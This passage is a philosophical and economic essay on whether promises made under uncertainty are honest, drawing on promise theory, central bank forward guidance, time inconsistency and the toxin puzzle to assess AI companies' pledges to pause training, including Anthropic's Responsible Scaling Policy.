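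Beddor argues in *Moorean Promises* for a stricter rule, that people should promise only what they know they will do. His main evidence is that it sounds absurd to say "I promise to mow your lawn, but I don't know whether I will." Speakers of Vietnamese, Afrikaans, Serbian, Mandarin and Japanese told him that similar sentences sound just as bad in their languages. People also give ignorance as a reason for refusing to promise. In 1973, when the North Vietnamese negotiator Lê Đức Thọ pressed Henry Kissinger to promise faster mine clearance, Kissinger answered, "I can't promise what I don't know."

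Beddor grants that a smoker may have a good reason to promise to quit, because the promise gives her an extra incentive. But he thinks the promise is still defective, just as an assertion that it will rain tomorrow would be defective if you made it because someone offered you a million dollars. His rule that promisers must know they will perform would exclude most corporate pledges that name a date. He also offers a weaker version, under which promisers must know that they will perform unless something excuses them, for readers who find the rule too demanding.

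The absurd sentences don't refute Marušić, who also thinks that a sincere promiser believes she will succeed. They are more of a problem for people who want to promise without believing they will succeed. If a company publishes "we will" while its managers privately say they have no idea, it is in effect saying Beddor's sentence, half in public and half in private.

Brinkerhoff (2021), in *The Promising Puzzle*, thinks promising conflicts with the evidence less often than Marušić supposes. She says our evidence often supports the belief that we will succeed where we or others have failed before, and that when it doesn't, we should not promise. D'Cruz and Kalef (2015), in *Promising to Try*, say much the same about the wartime couple. Even if two-thirds of people break this promise, the woman's promise does not go against the evidence if she knows something unusual about her relationship,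 or has a plan for staying faithful that differs from the plans that usually fail. Otherwise, she should not invite her partner to rely on it.

### Promising to try, and hoping

D'Cruz and Kalef think that responsible people who see a significant chance of failure promise only to try. An Olympic luger whose daughter begs her to promise a gold medal can promise to do her best. A friend with an unreliable car who promises to try to meet your train is warning you to have another way home. D'Cruz and Kalef extend the point to weakness of will. A piano student whose teacher demands three hours of practice a day may promise to try because her willpower is limited and she has other uses for it.

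In *What's wrong with promising to try?*, Marušić (2017) replies that a promise to try is always wrong when the act is entirely up to us, because it disguises a choice as a matter of circumstance. If a husband promises to try to be faithful, his wife may wonder what could prevent him. Marušić thinks promises to try are often suspect even when circumstances do matter. A guest who promises to try to come to a party, without saying what would keep him away, has in effect left himself free to stay at home.

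D'Cruz and Kalef admit that some promises to try are slippery. Their example is a car salesman who takes a deposit on Friday and promises only to try to hold the car until Monday. Holding a car takes little effort, so the word "try" suggests an obstacle that doesn't exist. An AI company that promised to try to have a safeguard ready by June would be like the luger. If it promised to try to pause, it would be more like the salesman, although it would be giving up far more money. If it then didn't pause, people outside the company couldn't tell whether it had honestly tried and failed or had decided not to.

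Rioux suggests that hope can fill the role that Marušić gives to belief. She describes Betsy, who has a poor record with exercise but decides to run a marathon. Betsy believes neither that she will run it nor that she won't. Because she hopes to, she looks for ways to avoid her old mistakes, trying new training plans, a running partner and an expensive coach. Rioux thinks Betsy's decision isn't insincere, and that seems right. But Betsy doesn't owe the run to anybody. D'Cruz and Kalef point out that people who merely decide to do something usually need less evidence than people who invite others to count on them. Hope can explain how a company works wholeheartedly towards an aspiration that it may well miss, but it doesn't entitle the company to phrase that aspiration as a promise.

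### Doubts about the world and doubts about oneself

In *Permissible Promise-Making Under Uncertainty*, Liberman (2019) thinks that whether someone may make a promise they doubt they can keep depends on where the doubt comes from. In her example, a farmer promises to hand over his farm to his daughter within a few years, but the government may seize the land first to build a highway. This uncertainty is external, and he can still promise in good faith as long as his daughter knows about the possible highway. If instead his friends jeer at him for leaving a farm to a woman, and he suspects that he will give in and leave it to his son, the uncertainty is internal. Liberman argues that he should not make the promise in this case. His doubt suggests that he isn't committed enough, and if he is committed, he has an unrealistic view of his own strength of will.

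Liberman allows a promiser small doubts about whether he will follow through, but the more the promise matters to the person who receives it, the less doubt she allows. She thinks many campaign promises fail her test, because politicians know how strongly donors and re-election will tempt them. In her view, a promiser with such doubts should find a way to strengthen his resolve before promising. In 2008 Carmen Trutanich, a candidate for Los Angeles city attorney, pledged that if he ran for higher office during his term, he would take out a full-page newspaper advertisement calling himself a liar. He ran for district attorney in 2012 and never placed the advertisement. Liberman remarks that he could have paid the newspaper in advance.

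Liberman and Marušić agree that a promiser should acknowledge external obstacles, but they disagree over whether she can set aside doubts about her own resolve. Marušić thinks she can, because her resolve is up to her. Liberman thinks those are the doubts that make a promise wrong. Marušić has a point about the promiser's own thinking, since dwelling on the chance of giving in may make it easier to give in. But this doesn't help the listener. The daughter loses the farm whether the government takes it or her father's nerve fails, and only he can warn her about his nerve.

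### When people call a promise a lie

In *Lying by promising*, Marsili (2016) tested whether ordinary speakers think someone lies by making a promise they don't intend, or don't expect, to keep. Each of 166 US residents, recruited online, read one of four short stories about a man called Coco and then said whether he had lied. In two of the stories, Coco promises his spouse that he won't drink at a party. In the other two, he is a mechanic who promises to repair a customer's car by next week.

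| Promise | Does Coco intend to keep it? | Does he expect to keep it? | Called it a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not to drink | No | No | 38 of 40 |
| Not to drink | No | Yes, as he thinks the hosts serve no alcohol | 40 of 44 |
| To repair the car | No | No | 39 of 41 |
| To repair the car | Yes | No, as the damage is too serious | 30 of 41 |

Most people called the promise a lie even when Coco meant to keep it but was almost certain that he would fail. They agreed less about that story than about the others, and about one in seven of those who read it found the question hard. Marsili wondered whether the yes-or-no format had pushed people into calling it a lie, so he asked another 104 people to rate their agreement on a seven-point scale. Of the 25 who read the same story, 22 rated the promise a lie. In a third experiment, 55 people could say separately whether Coco had been deceptive and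 whether he had lied, and 26 of the 29 who read that story still said that he had lied.

Good intentions therefore don't seem to excuse a promise the speaker thinks is hopeless. The closest corporate parallel is a company that announces a safeguard for June after its engineers have said June is almost impossible. The results are much weaker evidence about Marušić's cases, because Coco's obstacle is a badly damaged car and none of the stories has a speaker who doubts his own willpower. Coco is also almost certain to fail, whereas the woman with the partner at war may have a reasonable chance of keeping her word. The experiments also didn't test a mechanic who admits to the customer that the repair may not work.

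### Putting odds on one's own choice

Some decision theorists have argued that people can't sensibly assign probabilities to an act while they are still deciding whether to do it. If so, a company would have an excuse for not saying how likely it is to pause. Wolfgang Spohn argued for the claim in 1977 using bets. If you think rain is 70% likely, you should pay up to 70 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, so others can infer your probability from the most you will pay. Now suppose you are choosing between red and white wine, and the red is worth a dollar more to you. Someone offers you a 50-cent ticket that pays $2 if you drink the white. If you buy it and drink the white, you make $1.50, which more than makes up for missing the red. You should also buy a $50 ticket that pays $51.50, since the gain is the same. The break-even probability is 25% for the first ticket and about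 97% for the second, yet you would buy either, so no one can infer from your bets how likely you think you are to drink the white. Spohn added that such probabilities would be useless anyway, because people choose the option they like best, however likely they are to choose it.

Isaac Levi argued that if a rational agent could assign probabilities to her own options, deliberation would be pointless. She would have to be certain of choosing rationally, so she would assign zero probability to any option that the principles of rational choice exclude. Those principles would then have nothing left to rule out.

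In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek (2016) rejects both arguments. He argues that bets are a bad way to measure an event's probability when the bet itself affects the event. He is confident he will fall asleep tonight, but would be much less confident if a million dollars depended on it. He replies to Levi that a rational person need not be certain she will choose rationally, and that even if she were, she might still have to work out which choice is rational. He credits James Joyce with the point that a deliberator has better evidence about her choice than onlookers do, because she knows her own inclinations. Someone torn between two job offers can also reasonably think she is more likely to take one after its dean adds $10,000 to the salary.

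Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, criticised Spohn's and Levi's arguments for the thesis that deliberation crowds out prediction. Levi, in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, reports Rabinowicz's view that nobody had made a compelling case for the thesis and that, even if true, it would matter less than its supporters claimed. Levi disagreed on both counts. *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* (2018) treats much of the dispute as verbal, because Joyce and his opponents mean different things by "intention," "prediction" and "belief."

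The answer makes little difference to pledges, because even supporters of the thesis apply it only to the person deliberating, and only while she deliberates. Hájek notes that they let onlookers assign probabilities to what she will do, and that several of them let her do the same before she starts deliberating or after she finishes. A company usually publishes a pledge to pause long before it has to choose whether to stop. Its staff, its directors and outside forecasters can estimate what it will do. Hájek also thinks the thesis is especially implausible for groups.

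### A company's promise to pause

A company can stop training a model without anyone's help, so a pause is up to it in Marušić's sense. But a chief executive who promises a pause may have to leave the decision to her successor or the board, whereas a smoker who promises to quit will make the later decision himself. By Marušić's own reasoning, she should go by the evidence about what they will do. Treating the promise as the company's, like a contract that outlasts its managers, may be enough to put the company under an obligation, but it doesn't give today's managers grounds for confidence about a decision that other people will make for their own reasons.

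A company can revise its own policy, which causes a separate problem. As Beddor notes, a promise gives its recipient the right to release the promiser. Anthropic's board could approve changes to the 2023 pledge to pause, so in practice the company could release itself. Such a pledge may express a real decision, but it gives listeners less than an ordinary promise would.

Liberman's distinction between external obstacles and internal doubt helps sort the reasons a pause might not happen. Late safeguards trigger the pause, so they can't also be a reason for missing it. A government that seized the company and ordered it to carry on would be an external obstacle. A rival that pulls ahead is harder to classify. The company could still stop, but it would lose more by stopping, and a fear of giving in to that pressure is internal doubt. Anthropic, however, argued against pausing alone because doing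 so might leave everyone less safe. If so, the company has something like the excuse of Liberman's candidate who misses a rally to take an injured cyclist to hospital. But Liberman lets promisers count on a likely excuse only if their listeners know about it, and Anthropic's plain clause about rivals came a year after the pledge.

Leaders may also change their minds. Liberman does not call it weakness when a promiser reasonably comes to believe that another course is much better, but she says that a promise made in good faith has to hold when the promiser finds an option they like more. It may be hard to tell which has happened when an AI company is losing ground, because commercial pressure can persuade sincere people that pausing would be a mistake. A company that expects its view to shift this way has reason to doubt itself and ought to say so.

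Karnofsky's doubt that any leading AI company would pause alone was largely about what companies would choose. On Liberman's view, a company that shares this doubt about itself should not promise to pause. Marušić's theory wouldn't help a company that also thinks pausing alone would be a mistake, because he allows people to believe against the evidence only if they have decided that the act is worth doing. His theory also wouldn't help a company that wants the credit for pledging but expects to have no reason to follow through. Philosophers discuss this problem as the toxin puzzle.

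Marušić would let leaders promise a pause if they are convinced it is right, even when they know how hard it will be to carry out. Liberman would have them first arrange something that makes them more likely to carry it out. Her advice is better for a public pledge, because the officials and employees who rely on it can't see how determined the leaders are and will suffer much of the harm if that determination fails. The leaders can still follow Marušić in private by refusing to treat poor odds as a reason to give up, and they can do this without hiding the odds from anyone else.

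## The view that forecasts, promises and hopes should be stated separately

A company could publish the odds next to its promise. It might replace "We will have safeguard X before we train model Y" with separate statements that it wants to have X first, that it puts the chance of finishing X by June at 30%, and that it will delay training Y for up to six months if X is late. Outsiders could then compare the forecast with what happened and hold the company to the promised delay, and nobody would mistake the hope for a promise.

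The argument for stating forecasts and promises separately is that speakers can't control how listeners interpret a sentence that could be either. Listeners make plans based on their own reading, whatever the speaker meant. The best evidence comes from central banks, which have spent decades telling the public what they are likely to do with interest rates. Investors respond within minutes, and market prices record their response.

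### Forecasting interest rates and promising them

A central bank directly controls only a very short-term interest rate. The cost of mortgages and business loans depends more on where lenders expect that rate to be over the next few years, so the bank can change borrowing costs today by talking about its future decisions. Economists call this forward guidance. It matters most when the short-term rate is near zero, because the bank can't cut it much further.

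*Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance* (Campbell, Evans and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes two kinds of guidance that central banks give about future interest rates. Delphic guidance, named after the oracle at Delphi, is a forecast of the economy and of the rates the bank will probably set in response. Odyssean guidance, named after Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast, publicly commits the bank to a course of action. In a slump, the bank usually commits to keeping rates low for longer than the economy will need. If people believe the promise, they expect a boom and somewhat higher inflation later, and they spend more now. Once the boom arrives, the bank will be tempted to break the promise, because it has already raised spending during the slump (economists call this time inconsistency).

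The same announcement can therefore help or do nothing, depending on how people take it. Suppose investors expect an interest rate of 1.5% in two years' time, and the bank then says something that leads them to expect 1%. What matters to borrowers is the real rate, which is the interest rate minus inflation. With made-up but plausible figures:

| Expected in two years | Before the announcement | If people hear a forecast | If people hear a promise |
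|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rate | 1.5% | 1% | 1% |
| Inflation | 2% | 1.5% | 2.3% |
| Real rate | −0.5% | −0.5% | −1.3% |

If people hear a central bank's statement that interest rates will stay low as a forecast, they conclude that the bank has bad news about the economy. They then expect lower inflation too, so borrowing is no cheaper in real terms. If they hear it as a promise, they expect rates to stay low even after the economy improves. A company's pledge to pause AI development is similarly ambiguous. If officials hear "we expect to pause next year" as a forecast, they learn that danger is close or that safeguards are late, and they may hurry to regulate. If they hear it as a promise, they may decide they can wait.

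### What listeners heard

In August 2003 the US central bank, the Federal Reserve (the Fed), wanted investors to stop expecting an early rise in interest rates. According to Brookings' *What is forward guidance?* (2023), Fed chairman Alan Greenspan proposed telling them that the Fed's rate-setting committee believed it could keep policy loose "for a considerable period." Eight of the 18 members present wanted to drop the sentence. Greenspan assured one doubter that the phrase was very flexible and put it in anyway. The next day, a *Wall Street Journal* headline called it a "surprise commitment." The Fed raised rates ten months later.

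In January 2012 the Fed said it expected to keep rates exceptionally low until at least late 2014. Campbell and his co-authors thought this could be either a promise to keep rates low even after the economy recovered or just a description of what the Fed would normally do if the economy stayed weak. One of them, Charles Evans, ran the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and regularly attended meetings of the Fed's rate-setting committee, but they confined themselves to what the public could know. The economist Charles Calomiris was shocked by the suggestion that the Fed had been making commitments, and Michael Woodford, who had helped develop the theory of such promises, thought the Fed had issued only predictions.

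Campbell and his co-authors also looked at how professional forecasters reacted to the Fed's statements between 1994 and 2007. When a statement led markets to expect higher rates than before, forecasters lowered their predictions of unemployment and raised their predictions of inflation. A surprise decision to tighten policy should have had the opposite effect. The forecasters seem to have assumed that the Fed knew something good about the economy that they didn't. Campbell, Fisher and colleagues (2017), in *Forward Guidance and Macroeconomic Outcomes since the Financial Crisis*, later used direct measures of the Fed's private information and attributed these reactions entirely to Delphic guidance. They also estimated that the Fed would have done better by following a fixed rule in the first years after the 2008 crisis, but that its Odyssean guidance appears to have helped the economy from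 late 2011, after it began naming dates.

The European Central Bank (ECB) offers a cleaner test, because it announces its rate decision first and explains it at a press conference 45 minutes later. Andrade and Ferroni (2021), in *Delphic and Odyssean monetary policy shocks*, measured how far interest-rate swaps, whose prices reflect the short-term rates that investors expect, moved during those announcements. They then separated surprises about future rates from surprises about the current rate. When the ECB's words lowered the future rates investors expected, expected inflation fell too and share prices barely moved, although the prospect of lower rates should have raised both.

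To explain this, Andrade and Ferroni used a second set of contracts, whose prices reflect expected inflation. They assumed that Delphic news moves expected interest rates and expected inflation in the same direction, and that Odyssean news moves them in opposite directions. They then estimated how much of each kind of news the announcements contained. Because they assumed the different effects on expected inflation, only their other results are evidence for the theory. Share prices and growth forecasts fell when Delphic news lowered expected rates, but share prices, growth forecasts and output rose when Odyssean news lowered them. These opposite effects had been cancelling each other out. A central bank that watched only interest rates would see them fall in both cases and couldn't tell whether it had encouraged people or frightened them.

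Investors mostly took the ECB's surprises about future rates as Delphic (forecasts) before 2012 and as Odyssean (promises) after that. The ECB's change of wording may not be the only cause, because its rates reached zero in July 2012 and it began giving explicit guidance a year later. But Andrade and Ferroni found some evidence that the Delphic share shrank when ECB presidents talked less about never committing in advance. The July 2013 guidance said only that the ECB "expects" rates to stay low for an extended period. If investors took that as a promise, they did so even though the bank had worded it as a forecast.

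### How rare real promises are

Moessner, Jansen and de Haan (2015) reviewed the research and central banks' own statements in *Communication about future policy rates in theory and practice*, written for the Netherlands' central bank. They found that theorists nearly always assume a bank commits itself (Odyssean guidance), but that such guidance "does not exist in practice." They class Greenspan's "considerable period," the ECB's guidance and most other well-known examples as forecasts (Delphic guidance). One reason, according to Charles Bean, then at the Bank of England, is that a committee whose members change regularly cannot credibly bind its future members. The same reason applies to companies.

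Clear labels seem to help when a central bank uses them routinely. The central banks of New Zealand, Norway and Sweden regularly publish forecasts of their own interest rates and insist that these are not promises. If investors had ignored that label, they would have treated the published path as settled and paid less attention to economic news, but a study of Sweden that Moessner and her co-authors cite found no such drop in attention. Another study, of New Zealand and Norway, found that policymakers seemed reluctant to depart from the rates they had last forecast. Kevin Warsh said at his confirmation hearing to become Fed chair that the Fed's officials were human and held on to their published forecasts for too long. A bank can therefore label a forecast correctly, and the public can understand the label, but the bank may still treat the forecast as a partial commitment.

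Distant forecasts may also be of little use. One study found that the forecasts of New Zealand's central bank were excellent for the coming quarter, reasonable for the one after, and essentially useless beyond that. A central bank has more data and more practice at forecasting than an AI company predicting when a new safeguard will be ready.

Bassetto (2019), in *Forward guidance*, models a central bank that sends messages to households but doesn't have to do what it says. If households already know everything the bank knows, the bank can achieve any result without messages that it could achieve with them. The bank keeps a promise only if losing the public's trust would hurt it more than breaking the promise would help. But households can withdraw their trust from a bank that departs from the policy they expected, whether or not it announced that policy.

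Announcements become useful when the bank knows something that households don't, particularly about its own preferences. It can then use its existing credibility to tell them what it plans to do. Duarte (2019), in *Comment on “Forward guidance”*, points out that it remains unclear when a bank should do this instead of being more open in general.

Bassetto's result covers only which outcomes are possible, so a pledge could still affect which one people settle on by helping several cautious teams expect success instead of failure. Even so, the result suggests that much of a promise's value lies in what it reveals about the promiser. The leaders of an AI company know far better than outsiders how willing they are to pause. If they publish a sentence that could be either a promise or a hope, outsiders learn little about that willingness, which is what they most need to know.

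### Canada and Australia

On 21 April 2009 the Bank of Canada (2009) cut its policy rate to 0.25%, which it considered the lowest workable level. According to the headline of its announcement, the bank "commits to hold" that rate until the end of June 2010, conditional on the outlook for inflation. In the text below, the bank wrote that the rate "can be expected to remain" there, so it both promised and forecast the same rate in one announcement. To support the promise and the forecast, it lengthened some of its one- and three-month loans to financial institutions to six and twelve months, at rates between 0.25% and 0.5%.

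On 20 April 2010 the Bank of Canada withdrew the commitment, saying that the need for such an extraordinary policy was passing. On 1 June it raised the rate to 0.5%, a month before the end-of-June date it had named (Bank of Canada, 2010). The commitment's condition allowed this because the inflation outlook had changed. In April 2009 the bank had forecast that inflation would not return to its 2% target until the third quarter of 2011. A year later it expected inflation to run slightly above 2% over the coming year. Anyone could compare the two forecasts, so it is fair to say that the bank kept its conditional promise, though it would have broken an unconditional promise to wait until July.

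Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of Canada, argued in his 2012 speech *Guidance* that the commitment had worked because it was exceptional, explicit and simple. He also credited the extended loans and the public's trust in the inflation target. He contrasted the commitment with the bank's guidance in normal times, which he said "is never a promise." How much the commitment achieved is less certain. One study found little effect on the interest rates people expected, and another found some reduction in market rates.

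Australia's central bank fared much worse. By its own account, it kept its promise about interest rates but got its forecast badly wrong. In November 2020 it cut its rate to 0.1% and said that it would not raise it until inflation was "sustainably" between 2% and 3%, and that it did not expect to do so for at least three years. In February 2021 it changed this forecast to "until 2024 at the earliest." It then raised rates in May 2022, about twenty months before 2024 began. Inflation was above the target range and looked likely to persist, and the board judged that the economy had met its condition.

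Many Australians thought the Reserve Bank of Australia had broken its word. SBS reported that many had relied on its guidance when taking out mortgages. In November 2022 the bank's governor, Philip Lowe, apologised to a Senate committee. Reuters' *Australia's top central banker apologises for past rate guidance* (2022) reports his explanation that the guidance had depended on the economy developing as the bank predicted. The NZ Herald quotes him as saying "People did not hear the caveats" and calling this "a failure on our part."

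The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Review of the RBA's Approach to Forward Guidance* concluded that people had remembered the date because a date is simpler than a set of conditions. The bank had also been holding down the yield on a government bond due in April 2024, which made the date look firmer. Its board had considered describing the uncertainty more fully but worried that this would "muddy" its message of support for the economy. The bank also did not tell the public what it would do if the recovery went better than expected.

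This case is awkward for people who want separate statements, because the Australian bank put its promise and its forecast in different sentences with different verbs, and the public merged them anyway. The Canadian bank mixed the two more freely but raised rates only a month early, so there was no serious test of how Canadians had understood it. A separate forecast probably needs to include the odds that it is wrong and what the speaker will do if it is. The Australian bank drew a more cautious lesson and now prefers to explain how it makes decisions and let the public work out the timing, though it has not ruled out stronger guidance in another emergency.

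### Three jobs in one safety policy

Karnofsky has made a similar argument about Anthropic's RSP. He thinks the old policy was meant to do three jobs at once by pairing each dangerous capability with the safeguards it required. It recommended what all developers should do to make AI safe. It gave Anthropic a framework for publicly assessing the risks of its own models. It was also the company's plan, meant to make staff finish the safeguards quickly. Version 3.0 separates these jobs into the industry-wide recommendations, the risk reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap, respectively.

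His most persuasive complaint is that the plan interfered with the assessment. Because the promised pause depended on the result, he says, he felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models fell short of the higher thresholds or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think this led the company to make any unreasonable judgments. A risk report, by contrast, only has to describe the risk, and an alarming finding doesn't automatically trigger anything. The Australian central bank had a related problem. Dropping the 2024 forecast would have undermined its bond target, so it had a reason unrelated to the economy to keep the forecast.

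Karnofsky also thinks the recommendations made a bad plan. Anthropic had worked out its requirements by asking what would make the risk low, not what it could achieve in time. Staff preparing for the higher requirements could try approaches that were unlikely to work, or make small improvements and hope the requirements didn't apply soon. For the Roadmap, Anthropic asked the people who would do the work whether they thought each goal was feasible.

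Karnofsky's three functions still don't include a forecast of what Anthropic itself will do. Readers can see from a goal in the Roadmap what the company is aiming for, but they can't tell whether its managers think success is 90% or 40% likely unless the company gives the odds. Readers who have to guess may treat a goal's date as a promise, as Australian borrowers did.

### Moving the costly parts into the hopes

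Separate statements also let a company avoid promising things it would rather not do by calling them hopes. It can promise to publish reports, which costs little, and list the expensive safeguards only as hopes. Version 3.0 of the RSP is open to this criticism, and central banks have behaved in much the same way. Theorists have told them since the late 1990s that a believable promise could help in a slump, but the banks have nearly always chosen to forecast instead.

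Central banks, however, also make firm commitments. The Bank of Canada, for example, has had an explicit inflation target since 1991, and the public can judge it by that target even when its interest rate forecasts change. An AI company that restates its safeguards as hopes may have no comparable commitment left.

Karnofsky replies that no leading AI company would have paused alone anyway, so admitting it does little harm. He thinks regulators would be right to conclude that they can't leave safety to the companies. He expects the Roadmap to keep up the pressure on staff, because missing a public goal would embarrass the company, annoy its leaders and show up in performance reviews. Outsiders can also compare different companies' reports. He admits that the policy's text doesn't require those documents to be good, and that the Roadmap may put less pressure on people than the old commitments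 did.

His first reply works as a defence of honesty. If a company was never going to pause, withdrawing the promise corrects a false impression without removing any real protection. But a promise can matter even when the company will probably break it. If it raised the chance of a pause from 2% to 10%, giving it up made a pause less likely, however candid the new text is. The old policy also pushed Anthropic to build better filters against dangerous requests. Karnofsky credits most of that to a public goal backed by the leadership, not to the threat of a pause, but the two are hard to separate because staff worked under both.

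Stating forecasts, promises and hopes separately at least makes it easier to see when a company backs away from a commitment. A company that publishes one ambiguous sentence can get credit for a promise and later say it was only an aspiration. If it has to list its promises separately, employees and officials can see how few there are before relying on them, though they may still have no way to get more. A company that states an honest forecast and a sincere hope but makes no promises fully satisfies this view, and it remains free to train model Y without safeguard X.

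## The view that a pledge is honest only if something binds the pledger

A company that keeps its promises separate from its hopes may still lose little by breaking the promises. On a stricter view, a pledge is honest only if breaking it would leave the pledger worse off than keeping it. Otherwise the company is asking people to count on something it will have no reason to do, however sincere its managers feel when they make the pledge.

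Suppose a company has pledged to pause if its safeguards are late, and they are late. Pausing would cost it $30 million in lost sales and lost ground to rivals, but would also be worth $12 million to it because its managers want to avoid an accident. Pausing would therefore leave the company $18 million worse off than carrying on, so it will pause only if breaking the pledge would cost it at least that much.

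The managers may not know that cost when they make the pledge. Say they see a 30% chance of an outcry that would cost 25 in resignations and lost customers, and a 70% chance that few people would care and it would cost only 5. They will know which before they have to choose. An honest forecast is then a 30% chance that the company will pause, and a flat "we will pause" badly overstates that chance. But suppose the company first hands 15 to a trustee, who will give the money away if the company breaks its word. Breaking the pledge now costs 40 or 20, both more than 18, so the company can honestly forecast that it will pause. A legal penalty of the same size would have the same effect.

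### Time inconsistency

A plan is time-inconsistent if it is best when someone announces it but no longer best when it is time to carry it out. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) asked whether a person who is free to reconsider a spending plan will stick to it, even if nothing unexpected happens. He found that people generally won't if they care less about things merely because they are further in the future.

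Suppose someone gives today's discomforts and benefits full weight and all later ones half weight. An unpleasant job brings him discomfort of 6 on the day he does it and a benefit of 10 the day after. Today he wants to do it tomorrow, because the benefit counts as 5 and the discomfort as 3. Tomorrow the discomfort will count as 6 and the benefit still as 5, so he will put the job off again. In Strotz's model, people are sure to confirm their earlier plans only if they discount the future at a constant rate, like compound interest. With a constant rate, the importance of 1957 relative to 1958 is the same in 1957 as it was in 1956.

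Strotz thought a person who foresees this has two sensible strategies. One is to precommit, by removing the later option or attaching a penalty to it. Strotz had his university salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, even though this meant giving up interest. The other strategy, which he called consistent planning, is to choose the best plan among those the person will actually follow. A company that can't or won't bind itself can be honest in this second way, by pledging only what it expects to want to do when the time comes.

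Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that planners may abandon their plans even if nobody is impatient. Suppose a government does not want people to build houses on a flood plain, but would build expensive dams to protect any houses there. It announces that it will build no dams. People foresee that it will change its mind once they have moved in, so they build houses, and the government builds the dams. Patents raise a similar problem. A government wants to promise inventors a monopoly, but once an invention exists, everyone else would be better off if the government let anybody copy it.

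Their main example was inflation. They assumed that unemployment falls below its normal rate only when inflation is higher than people expected:

unemployment = normal rate + λ × (expected inflation − actual inflation)

If people expect no inflation, the government can reduce unemployment by creating some. People know this, so they expect inflation, which tempts the government to create still more. Expectations stop rising only when further inflation would do more harm than the extra jobs are worth. By then people correctly expect the high inflation they get, so unemployment is back at its normal rate. The government would have done better if something had compelled it to keep prices stable.

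Kydland and Prescott stressed that this problem can arise even when the government weighs all the future effects of each decision. It arises because the government can't make its later self take account of how people respond in advance to what they expect it to do. The problem doesn't require a selfish government either. *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* (Stokey, 2003) points out that it can arise in a society where every household is identical.

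A company's pledge to pause AI development has the same structure. The company benefits early, when engineers join because of the pledge or officials decide not to regulate. By the time a pause is due, the company already has those benefits, and only the cost remains. Strotz's problem may make this worse, because this quarter's lost sales look larger than a catastrophe that may never happen.

### Binding oneself in advance

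Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that being able to choose freely and rationally at every moment can be a disadvantage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* retells an example that Derek Parfit based on this idea. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational and begs the robber to go ahead. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber's best course is to leave before the police arrive.

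Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* made Odysseus the standard example of self-binding. Odysseus had himself tied up so that he could not steer towards the Sirens, and he told his crew to ignore him if he asked for release. A company that deposits money with a trustee has only made breaking its pledge more expensive. It would have to let an outside body block its training runs to bind itself as Odysseus did.

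Anthropic's own board could release the company from the Responsible Scaling Policy, but Karnofsky objects that "we can revise anytime" doesn't describe his experience, since changing the policy took him about a year of hard work. The effort required to abandon the pledge bound the company a little, though it was probably a far smaller burden than a long pause.

### The toxin puzzle

Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, gave a reason to doubt that a company can always form a firm intention to keep its word, which someone might propose as a substitute for being bound. In his example, a billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention, and the money will be in your account hours before you are due to drink.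 You are free to change your mind once you have been paid.

Most people would gladly suffer a day's illness for a million dollars. But by tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking the toxin will only make you ill. You can tell tonight that you will have no reason to drink it, so it is hard to see how you can intend to. Planning to form the intention and drop it after midnight doesn't help, because someone with that plan doesn't intend to drink. Kavka concluded that we can't intend something just because intending it would pay, since our reasons for acting limit what we can intend in the way that evidence limits what we can believe.

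The billionaire's contract in Kavka's story forbids you from giving yourself a reason to drink the toxin, such as by signing away all your assets to a political party you hate if you don't. Companies face no such ban, so a company that wants to be sincere about a pledge it expects to regret can give itself a reason to keep it. But no brain scanner checks a company's intentions, so it can also collect the benefits of a pledge without intending to keep it. Outsiders should therefore care whether anything binds it.

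David Gauthier thought you should drink the toxin. In *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier, 1994), he pointed out that it would be worth spending a miserable night strapped to a couch, with a tube set to pour the toxin into your mouth in the morning, if that was the only way to convince the billionaire. Deciding to drink must then be better still, because it spares you the night on the couch. Gauthier judged ways of deliberating by how well people's lives go if they use them. People who stick to such decisions end up richer than people who reconsider, so he called sticking to them rational.

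Edward McClennen reached a similar conclusion with his idea of resolute choice, in which a person adopts a plan and lets it govern their later choices. According to *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, he thought the later self has an incentive to honour the plan when doing so gives the best outcome for the person's earlier and later selves together. In the toxin case, the person who drinks the toxin is a millionaire because of the plan.

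Many philosophers find it absurd to drink poison for nothing. Mele (1996) criticised both replies in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*. A common objection is that Gauthier shows only that being the kind of person who drinks would be beneficial, which doesn't make drinking rational. Duncan MacIntosh raised a related dilemma about Gauthier's theory. If a person can revoke their resolve, they have good reason to do so when the time comes, and if they can't, they don't act on it voluntarily.

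Even if Gauthier is right, his theory supports fewer pledges than it seems to. He thinks you should keep a commitment only if keeping it leaves you better off than if you had never made it. Suppose the pledge to pause brought the company 25 in goodwill. Pausing leaves it 18 worse off on balance, so it is still 7 ahead and should pause. Now suppose the pledge brought only 10, but the company thought it had a one-in-four chance of having to pause. The expected loss was 4.5, so the pledge looked worthwhile. If the company does have to pause, it will be 8 worse off than if it had never pledged. By Gauthier's test it then has no reason to pause, and if it could foresee this, it could not have made the pledge sincerely.

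Gauthier gets round this by treating the pledge as part of a general policy of keeping one's word, whose benefits across many cases can outweigh one bad loss. But he excludes commitments that would be disastrous to carry out, because the policy's benefits could not make up for the harm. A pledge to pause for years while rivals continue might be such a commitment. He also assumes that the listener is a good judge of sincerity and the speaker a poor liar. This may be true of neighbouring farmers, his main example, but rarely of a company and the public.

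A company must be bound for its pledge to be honest only when it expects to have too little reason to do what it promises. If pausing were worth 35 to the company instead of 12, it would pause for its own reasons and could say so. The toxin puzzle therefore doesn't show that every honest pledge needs an outside penalty.

### Trials of commitment devices

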